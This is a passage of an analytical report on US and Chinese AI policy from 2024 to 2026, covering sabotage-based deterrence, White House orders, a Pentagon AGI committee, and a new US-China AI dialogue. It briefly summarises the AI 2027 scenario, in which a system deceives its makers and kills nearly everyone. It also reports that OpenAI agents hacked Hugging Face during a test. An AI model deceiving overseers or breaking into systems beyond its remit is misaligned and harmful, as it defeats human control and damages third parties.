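Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make use of this danger. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a country would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If both countries expect this, neither has much reason to make such a bid. They believe that sabotage is relatively easy and that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not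 their leaders recognise it.

Governments could make the standoff safer by saying in advance which projects they would consider a threat, and by building large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and use AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces, so they oppose only one kind of competition with China. They hope prosperity and better relations will eventually let the rival powers develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and with an agreement to share the benefits.

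Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and if the threat is believable, it never has to carry it out. Under MAIM, a government has to decide when a rival's research has become intolerable and then act first. It could easily misjudge, because an intelligence explosion might consist of software improving inside buildings that look unchanged in satellite images. It could also strike too late, after the rival had copied the system elsewhere.

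Some critics doubt that the threat would be believable. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and themselves consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. If cyberattacks couldn't, bombing would be the only option left.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising, especially if evidence appears that a catastrophe or a decisive Chinese lead is close. Unlike a race, which speeds both countries up, deterrence would at least slow them down. But they think it would only delay superintelligence, and that any attack could escalate. They also point out that as AI projects become better protected against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would come to depend on missiles and become dangerously unstable.

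That last objection exposes a conflict with one of the most widely shared recommendations in this debate, made by Aschenbrenner, Matheny and many others, that American labs should protect their models from Chinese spies. Much of the same protection would keep out Chinese saboteurs, so a government that followed this advice would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues hope will keep the peace. It could protect the models and leave the power supply exposed, but a government is unlikely to leave its most important project open to attack on purpose.

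### What the winner does next

Gwern Branwen's objection applies even if the United States wins the race without a war and keeps control of its AI. In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, and on his own site as *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he asks what the winner would do with its lead before other countries imitated or stole its AGI.

Branwen compares an AI race with the race to build the atomic bomb. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Branwen thinks that once the project's leaders knew neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, they should have asked what the bomb was for. They built it anyway and gave the Soviet Union a reason to build one. Bombing Moscow might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do that. He expects the winner of an AI race to be in the same position,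 with a lead that it could make permanent only by doing something terrible.

Branwen calls it "an unserious response" to suggest that a superintelligence could find a better plan. If every workable plan involves crippling China, a superintelligence doesn't help a government that is unwilling to do that. He may be too confident that no other plan exists, since a superintelligence might, for example, invent defences that made everyone safer. But a government would be taking a large risk now in the hope of such an invention later.

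Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to win the lead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting American safety rules. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. Then the United States would have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use its victory for that purpose.

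In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side on whether the United States should have a state project, but she asks its leaders to plan from the start for how it would end. She thinks they would need a way to use their advantage without resorting to violence, taking away their rivals' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She admits that this "may prove impossible", in which case she says the project should prioritize diplomacy. She also wants two kinds of safeguard that the Commission had not recommended: a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and staff who can call an emergency pause.

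Rendall and colleagues suggest a more modest form of cooperation than a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have harmed America too. They argue that a country that learns how to control advanced AI should likewise tell its rivals how to do it. This requires little trust, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and a government that believed it was in a race might want to keep those to itself.

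### Did these papers make the race more attractive?

These papers came out too late to have influenced the Commission's proposal, but they may have influenced officials afterwards. Katzke and Futerman took from Aschenbrenner and others the claim that AGI might let one country dominate the rest, and used it to argue against a race. Hendrycks and his colleagues, who included Schmidt, made the claim themselves, and their readers had reason to listen to Schmidt. In 2021 his commission had expected AI's power to come from wide use across the economy and the armed forces, but now he was describing a technology that might give one country dominance.

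The press reported both the claim and the conclusion. The Washington Times (2025) began its article on a podcast interview with Hendrycks with his warning that superintelligence could start a new Cold War and tip the military balance. Time's author page for Hendrycks lists "The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI", an article he wrote with Schmidt. But Fortune (2025) and Semafor led with their opposition to a Manhattan Project, as did some of the other headlines that CAIS AF, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre, collected on its website. Anyone who followed the coverage would almost certainly have seen that they opposed the project.

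The lobbyists were less careful. In a statement published by CAIS AF, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" and said that superintelligence could "fundamentally alter global balances of power". He asked policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". He also mentioned deterrence, but an official who wanted to race could have agreed with all three quoted phrases.

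Hendrycks and colleagues defend their openness by citing the nuclear strategists who insisted on "thinking about the unthinkable". The phrase comes from Herman Kahn, who argued that refusing to study nuclear war would not make it less likely. Their proposal also depends on governments understanding what is at stake, because a country can't deter a rival from building superintelligence if the rival doesn't know why anyone would object.

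Katzke and Futerman have a similar reason. They expect two governments to hold back only if both understand the danger, and they quote the arms control scholar Allan Krass, who wrote that verification can only help countries that already recognise that an arms race is futile. They were also answering people who already accepted the power claim, and granting it let them argue about what follows from it without first having a long argument about the future of technology.

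This defence works if readers accept the whole argument. Rendall and colleagues note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but are also less likely to start a war to prevent it. Someone who convinces these officials only that superintelligence would be powerful removes that protection against war without yet giving them a reason for restraint.

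## White House documents and officials' replies to warnings

By late 2024 the power claim was so common that American officials could find it even in papers by people who opposed a race. Over the next thirteen months, two administrations set out their AI policies in a series of documents. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, and both gave competition with other countries as a reason. The public texts did not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence".

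### Biden's national security memorandum

President Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, four weeks before the Commission published its proposal. He had ordered the memorandum in his executive order of October 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, so the essay did not influence the decision to write one, though it could have influenced the wording.

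In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that a government that adopted AI too slowly "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He thought these competitors might soon spend more on research than American companies could without government help. The passages that give his reasons do not name China, but most readers would have understood that he meant it.

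The National Security Commission on AI had expected power to come from using AI widely. Biden's staff wanted that too, but put more weight on having the best models. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) stated the "fundamental premise" that advances at the frontier of AI would soon matter for national security. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) called the American lead in the most advanced models vital.

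The drafters relied on some of the same trends as Aschenbrenner and saw "little sign of abating" in any of them, but they made no forecast like his. They concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". Their examples of technologies that had given the United States "a decisive edge" were radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. All three brought large advantages, but other countries later acquired them.

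The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, gives more attention to loss of control than anything the White House published in the following year. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

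An AI system that acts maliciously by itself and builds others like it is close to what Rendall and colleagues fear. The order also covers a terrorist who releases an AI agent to attack a power grid, so it isn't proof that Biden's staff expected a system to act against its developers. But they defined AI safety to include harm from "unintended behavior" as well as from misuse. A government that cared only about China would have had less reason to do that, so the warnings probably did change policy in this case.

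The change added to the policy of leading in AI without limiting it. If the institute found a dangerous model, it could send the developer its findings and recommendations. Biden did not say what would happen if the developer ignored them. In the same document he told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and visas for foreign AI experts.

Biden also ordered intelligence agencies to look for threats to American AI companies, and named model weights among the things worth protecting. Aschenbrenner had called for this four months earlier. Biden's stated reason was that foreign states had long stolen American research.

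### Trump's AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office, and his administration published its own plan on 23 July 2025. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprinted the plan's introduction with comments from its researchers in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. Schmidt's commission had rejected the comparison with the space race four years earlier.

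The prize, however, is much smaller than Aschenbrenner's. The drafters expected the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set the world's technical standards and enjoy broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means everything from chips to applications, and the customers who depend on them. A country can lose such a lead and win it back, as companies do, whereas Premise 1 of the argument for racing requires a permanent lead.

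The drafters' export plans also fit a contest over markets. They wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Janet Egan of CNAS contrasted this with Biden's approach, which culminated in a January 2025 rule on worldwide access to AI chips. Trump withdrew that rule and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. If his advisers had thought that a few large computing centres would decide who ruled the world, they would probably have worried more about building some abroad. They did want tighter controls on China, including ways to check a chip's location, but officials who never thought about AGI had also wanted tighter controls.

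Dean Ball, who had criticized the Commission's proposal in detail, worked on the plan as a White House adviser. The plan does not propose a government project to build AGI. Its closest equivalent to the Commission's DX rating is a suggestion that the Pentagon arrange priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency. The drafters also asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which is sensible because they don't yet know what those projects are.

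AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a weaker version of the claim about control. One section acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they find it hard to predict what it will do. The section then says that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, but not that such a model might have goals its makers never intended, as someone worried about loss of control would add. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack.

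America's AI Action Plan called for the government to test leading models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It justified the tests partly on the grounds that America was ahead, so the risks in its models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Tests that Biden's staff had justified mainly by the danger of the models themselves now also served as intelligence about rivals.

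Safety researchers had asked for much of this work, and an administration hostile to regulation gave them some of it. They may have influenced the list of research topics. But the plan's reasons are military and commercial, and an official could carry out all its recommendations without believing that AI might escape human control.

### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

On 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's proposal, Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials were also comparing the mission to the Apollo programme. Kuiken had also used the two names interchangeably.

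The Genesis Mission is a plan to use AI in science by having the Department of Energy connect its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's large collections of scientific data in a single platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems worth tackling, in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

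The Commission had wanted the government to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts and first claim on the country's chips. Trump's order grants neither, and much of the work depends on money that Congress had not yet approved. The order's comparison to the Manhattan Project also has a simple explanation unrelated to AGI. The project helped lay the foundation for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, as the order points out, so anyone giving those laboratories a big new task would probably mention it.

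Trump again wrote of a race for "global technology dominance", this time without naming the other competitors. The order does not mention loss of control, even though he wanted laboratories where AI systems could carry out experiments autonomously. Its security rules deal with hackers, secret data and the vetting of outside users. The Commission and the warnings contributed at most a phrase to the order.

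A real AGI programme would need AGI as its goal, someone in charge, and enough money and chips to have a chance of succeeding. By early October 2026, neither Congress nor the White House had publicly created one. Private companies still ran American AGI development and were spending far more on it than any public programme.

A secret programme is possible, since Biden's memorandum has a classified annex and the Commission made a classified recommendation in 2025. But one on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need enormous data centres and many of the researchers who now work for AI companies, and somebody would probably notice those researchers leaving. A small classified project would be easier to hide, but it would be much less like what the Commission asked for.

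### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress went further than the White House in one respect, by putting the term "artificial general intelligence" into law. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, who had brought up the pause letter at the 2023 hearing, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials and officers. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

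Rounds's bill was largely about getting AGI and facing adversaries who had it. The committee would write a strategy for adopting AGI, including "ethical and policy guardrails" and ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loans. It would also assess American adversaries' progress "towards the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", a phrase that presupposes they have that goal.

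Congress changed a good deal before it passed the provision as part of the annual defence bill. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on the compromise text in early December, and it became law on the 18th. The final version is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025):

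- The committee has a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.
- It must write a policy for evaluating and governing systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, and for reducing their risks.
- It must assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries, which leaves open whether there is any.
- Its strategy must include guardrails that keep humans making decisions "to the extent practical", and an assessment that covers people's ability to override AI.
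- The loans and purchase commitments are gone, and so is the definition of AGI.

The clause about overriding AI comes closest to the control claim, because people could not override a system that resisted correction in the way the warnings describe. But legislators placed the clause in a passage about how AI might affect military commanders, who have always wanted to be able to countermand an order. They asked for an assessment but did not prohibit the Pentagon from using a system that nobody could override.

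In a legal commentary on the defence act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which are meant to speed up adoption. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbies for AI safeguards, lists the committee as one of the five. People who wanted more caution evidently thought the final text included something they wanted, and people who wanted the Pentagon to beat China to AGI could think the same.

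In May 2024, Rounds and three other senators asked for a definition of AGI and an estimate of how likely it was. Nineteen months later, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but did not define it. The warnings may have helped bring the subject before Congress, and the clauses on risk and human override are small but real policy changes. Legislators still wanted to know whether anyone was racing to build AGI before they funded such an effort.

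The secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Its report, which must have a public version, is due on 31 January 2027.

### Vance and the scenario *AI 2027*

It is usually hard to tell whether an official has read a warning, but Vice President JD Vance read one and answered a question about it.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive. In the story, an American company automates its own research while a Chinese rival, which has stolen one of its models, follows a few months behind. The American company's staff then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the people in charge carry on because China is so close, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and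 build a system they can trust.

The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast on 15 May (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later he released an interview with Vance (Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*), who said he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

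When Douthat asked about the control claim, Vance answered with the rivalry argument, much as Kuiken had with Axios three months earlier. But Vance did not say that the danger was imaginary or that engineers would solve the problem. In effect, he gave the same reasoning as the officials in the scenario's first ending, who also carry on because they fear China.

He objected to stopping alone, which Katzke and Futerman don't recommend either, so his answer is less hostile to a pause than it sounds. He may have been willing to stop if China did, or he may have been sure that China never would and left that unsaid out of politeness.

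The warning had no visible effect on policy. In February, before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. The Action Plan, published two months after his talk with Douthat, quoted the Paris speech on the harm that regulation could do. One podcast interview with Vance is weak evidence about a whole government, but it does rule out the idea that everyone near the top of the administration favoured speed because nobody had told them about loss of control.

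### The warnings of September 2026

The most prominent warnings since 2023 came after AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Geoffrey Hinton briefed Congress the same month.

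Amodei had once hoped for an "eternal 1991", so he was harder to dismiss as an opponent of American power than most of the people who had called for a pause in 2023. He and his main competitor now both wanted to control the pace of AI development.

Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026). Cybernews reported in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* that he has argued strict oversight would weaken the country against China. He also said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing the technology, although his administration had just announced a dialogue with China on AI.

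But the same day, 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

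The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first proposal, though an auditor who reviews procedures once a year would see much less than an evaluator who works at the company. The other two proposals would have made the companies, or the countries, agree on a pace, and the Accord has nothing comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outsiders before they came to the White House, so the Accord mainly added four more companies, two of which, Google and Nvidia, are larger than either Anthropic or OpenAI.

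If the warnings affected Trump at all, it was here, but the summer's incidents make it hard to be sure. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. After that, even a president who had never heard of extinction risk could have wanted the companies to hire auditors. The executives may also have preferred an accord to a law for business reasons.

The attack on Hugging Face was a milder version of the shock that Aschenbrenner had expected to frighten Washington into starting a government project. Washington instead asked the companies to supervise themselves.

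### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Also on 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows. It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order does not change the wording of existing laws.

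Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported that Trump's reason for the new term was that today's best systems have gone beyond what people used to mean by artificial intelligence. The term did not yet have a federal definition, and he told the administration to propose one. Trump's order applies it to chatbots that government offices already use, whereas Bostrom and the people who warned of extinction had used it for a future machine.

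Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" but dropped the part of its meaning that made it frightening, a very clear case of a change in vocabulary alone. He may have picked up the word from the warnings, from Aschenbrenner's admirers or from the companies. Meta, for instance, had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

The order also makes borrowed wording nearly useless as evidence. Before it, an official who wrote about superintelligence had probably encountered the idea in a forecast or warning. Now an official might write "Super Intelligence" when describing ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax returns, because the president ordered the use of the term.

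### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and firms that run critical infrastructure.

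The Force is a committee, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not be a research laboratory. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the government should respond.

Trump told the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". This suggests a lead to be maintained rather than a race with a finishing line, and on this point Trump sounds more like Jake Sullivan in 2022 than like Aschenbrenner. Clayton gave the familiar reason, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but did not explain what would happen to the country that came second.

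The Force will also examine how companies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the government, and how officials could respond better with their existing powers. A system that escaped its developer's control would be such an incident, as the attack on Hugging Face was. But reporting helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone is still able to respond. The people who warn of extinction want to prevent the first serious failure because they think it could kill everyone.

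According to Eastern Eye, Clayton has said of AI that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it". His mandate is loose enough for him to recommend mandatory safety tests, a national AGI project or very little. If the deadline runs from the announcement, his report is due around 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's report on AGI.

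## What Chinese officials said

The commissioners wanted an AGI programme partly because China might already have one. Chinese leaders could have read the proposal and reasoned the same way about the United States, but no reply from a Chinese ministry or embassy is publicly known. In public, Chinese officials talked far more about the chips their companies couldn't buy and the international rules they wanted.

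### Replies to the AGI proposal

Nobody mentioned the Commission at the Chinese foreign ministry's first regular press briefing after the Commission's report (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, 2024). Reporters asked about Pakistan, Brazil, Taiwan and Russia's new nuclear doctrine. The Commission did not come up at the briefings on 22 November (*MFA Regular Press Conference*, 2024) or 25 November (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2024*, 2024) either. Reuters had already run a story on the AGI proposal, but on the 25th its reporter asked about planned American export restrictions.

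Spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask, so the journalists are partly responsible for this silence. But the ministry can also publish answers of its own, and after the briefing on 22 November it added one about whether Taiwan's leader should be allowed to pass through the United States. It published nothing similar about AGI, probably because it saw no need to answer an advisory panel. When the White House accused China of stealing AI technology in April 2026, the ministry replied the next day.

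State newspapers did cover the proposal. In the China Daily news story *US report on China slammed*, Xu and Yang (2024) asked an American communications professor about it. He said that the United States treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat and that this left no room for cooperation. They also quoted a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but only on trade.

The closest thing to a Chinese reply is a Global Times opinion article of 30 December, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). Its author worked at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry. Despite the hostile headline, much of the article is close to admiring. The author thought the plan was meant to keep American technology dominant and help the economy grow, and said other countries should take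 it as a call to put innovation first. The author also praised the original Manhattan Project for concentrating people and resources on one hard problem. The article mentions neither loss of control nor any military advantage from AGI.

Dean Ball had worried that an American crash programme would persuade China to start its own, and this article could encourage a Chinese official to propose one. But its author was not speaking for the government, and the article appeared in a newspaper's English edition, where Chinese officials are unlikely to look for advice on industrial policy.

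### From the United Nations to Shanghai

Chinese diplomats were talking about losing control of AI more than a year before the Commission's proposal. In July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

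*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his speech along with other Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. The institute picked passages that make China look like a willing partner and left out what Chinese officials were saying about chips, sometimes in the same documents.

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and encouraged the use of AI to prevent AI risks. It also objected to countries that disrupt the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and coercion. The ministry did not name the United States but clearly meant it, since the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls that same month.

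In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a summit in Britain and calls for international cooperation on the risks of AI. The two governments held their first official talks on the subject on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, they issued no joint statement and agreed on no specific project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls.

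The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, and technical agencies supported it. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted the talks mainly to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which was more interested in managing specific risks.

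China also courted developing countries. In September 2024 it held a meeting with Zambia at the United Nations to launch a plan for helping other states build AI capabilities. A reporter raised this at the foreign ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* of 26 September.

On 16 November 2024, three days before the Commission published its report, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such agreement between the two countries' leaders. It was easy to reach, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement did not restrict the AI either country could build, so both could have complied with it while racing to AGI.

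Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to criticising a race when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He said China was ready to discuss strong rules under the United Nations, so that AI would be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

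In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global framework for AI governance as soon as possible. He proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, and the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan came out three days after Trump's Action Plan, which described a "race to achieve global dominance", but it was probably not a reply. The conference takes place every summer, and officials could hardly have written the plan in three days.

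### Chips, copied models and "hegemonic behavior"

Chinese officials used much harsher language when American measures threatened Chinese companies. When the Reuters reporter asked about export restrictions on 25 November 2024, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused the United States of "malicious attempts to block and suppress China" and promised "resolute measures" to defend Chinese companies. At the Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)*, a reporter asked about a plan to blacklist as many as 200 Chinese chip companies, and the spokesman gave much the same answer.

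In 2026 the two governments also argued over whether Chinese companies were copying American models. On 23 April the White House accused China of stealing from American AI labs "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). The next day Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop "technological coercion" (CGTN, 2026, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*).

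On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which it said was among the best in the world on several tests. American officials suspected Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which is a cheap way to copy abilities that someone else paid to develop. The officials talked of an investigation and possible sanctions.

China's commerce ministry called this "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", in a statement that the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). The ministry said the Americans had no evidence. It argued that some Chinese models already led the world, and that Chinese companies had released theirs too soon after the American ones to have copied them. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.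 CSET points out that the ministry was denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everybody distils. The ministry then asked Washington for more dialogue on AI.

Both 2026 statements answered accusations of theft. As with the complaints about export controls, a ministry was defending Chinese companies whose business the United States had threatened. Chinese officials answered American talk of a race more vaguely. Ding's gray rhino remark is one example. For another, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Xi's speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, in which he said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Neither man named the United States. Ding spoke two months after the Commission's proposal and one day after Trump returned to office, and he could have been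 thinking of either, or of the chip controls.

It isn't surprising that the ministries concentrated on chip controls, because the controls were costing Chinese companies money while the AGI programme existed only on paper. Their statements give little support to the fear that American talk of a race would alarm China into joining one. But the ministries would have said much the same if Chinese leaders were alarmed and had decided not to show it.

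### One dialogue with two names

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May Guo announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced it, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. That goal was an easy place to start, because neither government gains if terrorists get such a model.

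Trump was less sure about going further. He told Fox News that the two leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested the governments discuss chip exports in meetings separate from the AI talks, to improve the atmosphere. China had raised its complaint about chips in the 2024 AI talks.

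The new dialogue began within the trade negotiations anyway. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held a first session during that month's economic talks. The next day, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

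The U.S. and Chinese governments described this agreement in nearly identical words, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements. The White House wrote of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI".

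By then, Trump was using "super intelligence" for all AI, not just the future technology Bostrom described, so there is no sign that the Americans wanted to discuss that technology and the Chinese insisted on something more modest.

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry was more careful. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that countries could look for consensus as the technology develops. Chinese officials went on saying "artificial intelligence", so their government presumably had not accepted the new term. They may have wanted to humour Trump without adopting it. China also sends its proposals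 to the United Nations, where everyone else says "AI".

The dialogue's agenda changed more than its name. In May Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, and by late September he was also mentioning autonomous agents that nobody could control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent told an audience in November he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such methods are part of what people who make the control claim want governments to discuss. Here too, either the warnings or the summer's hacking could have put them on the agenda.

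An incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

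Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology "always under human control", according to a Xinhua report cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. At the regional summit Xi chaired that day, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" and needed care, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

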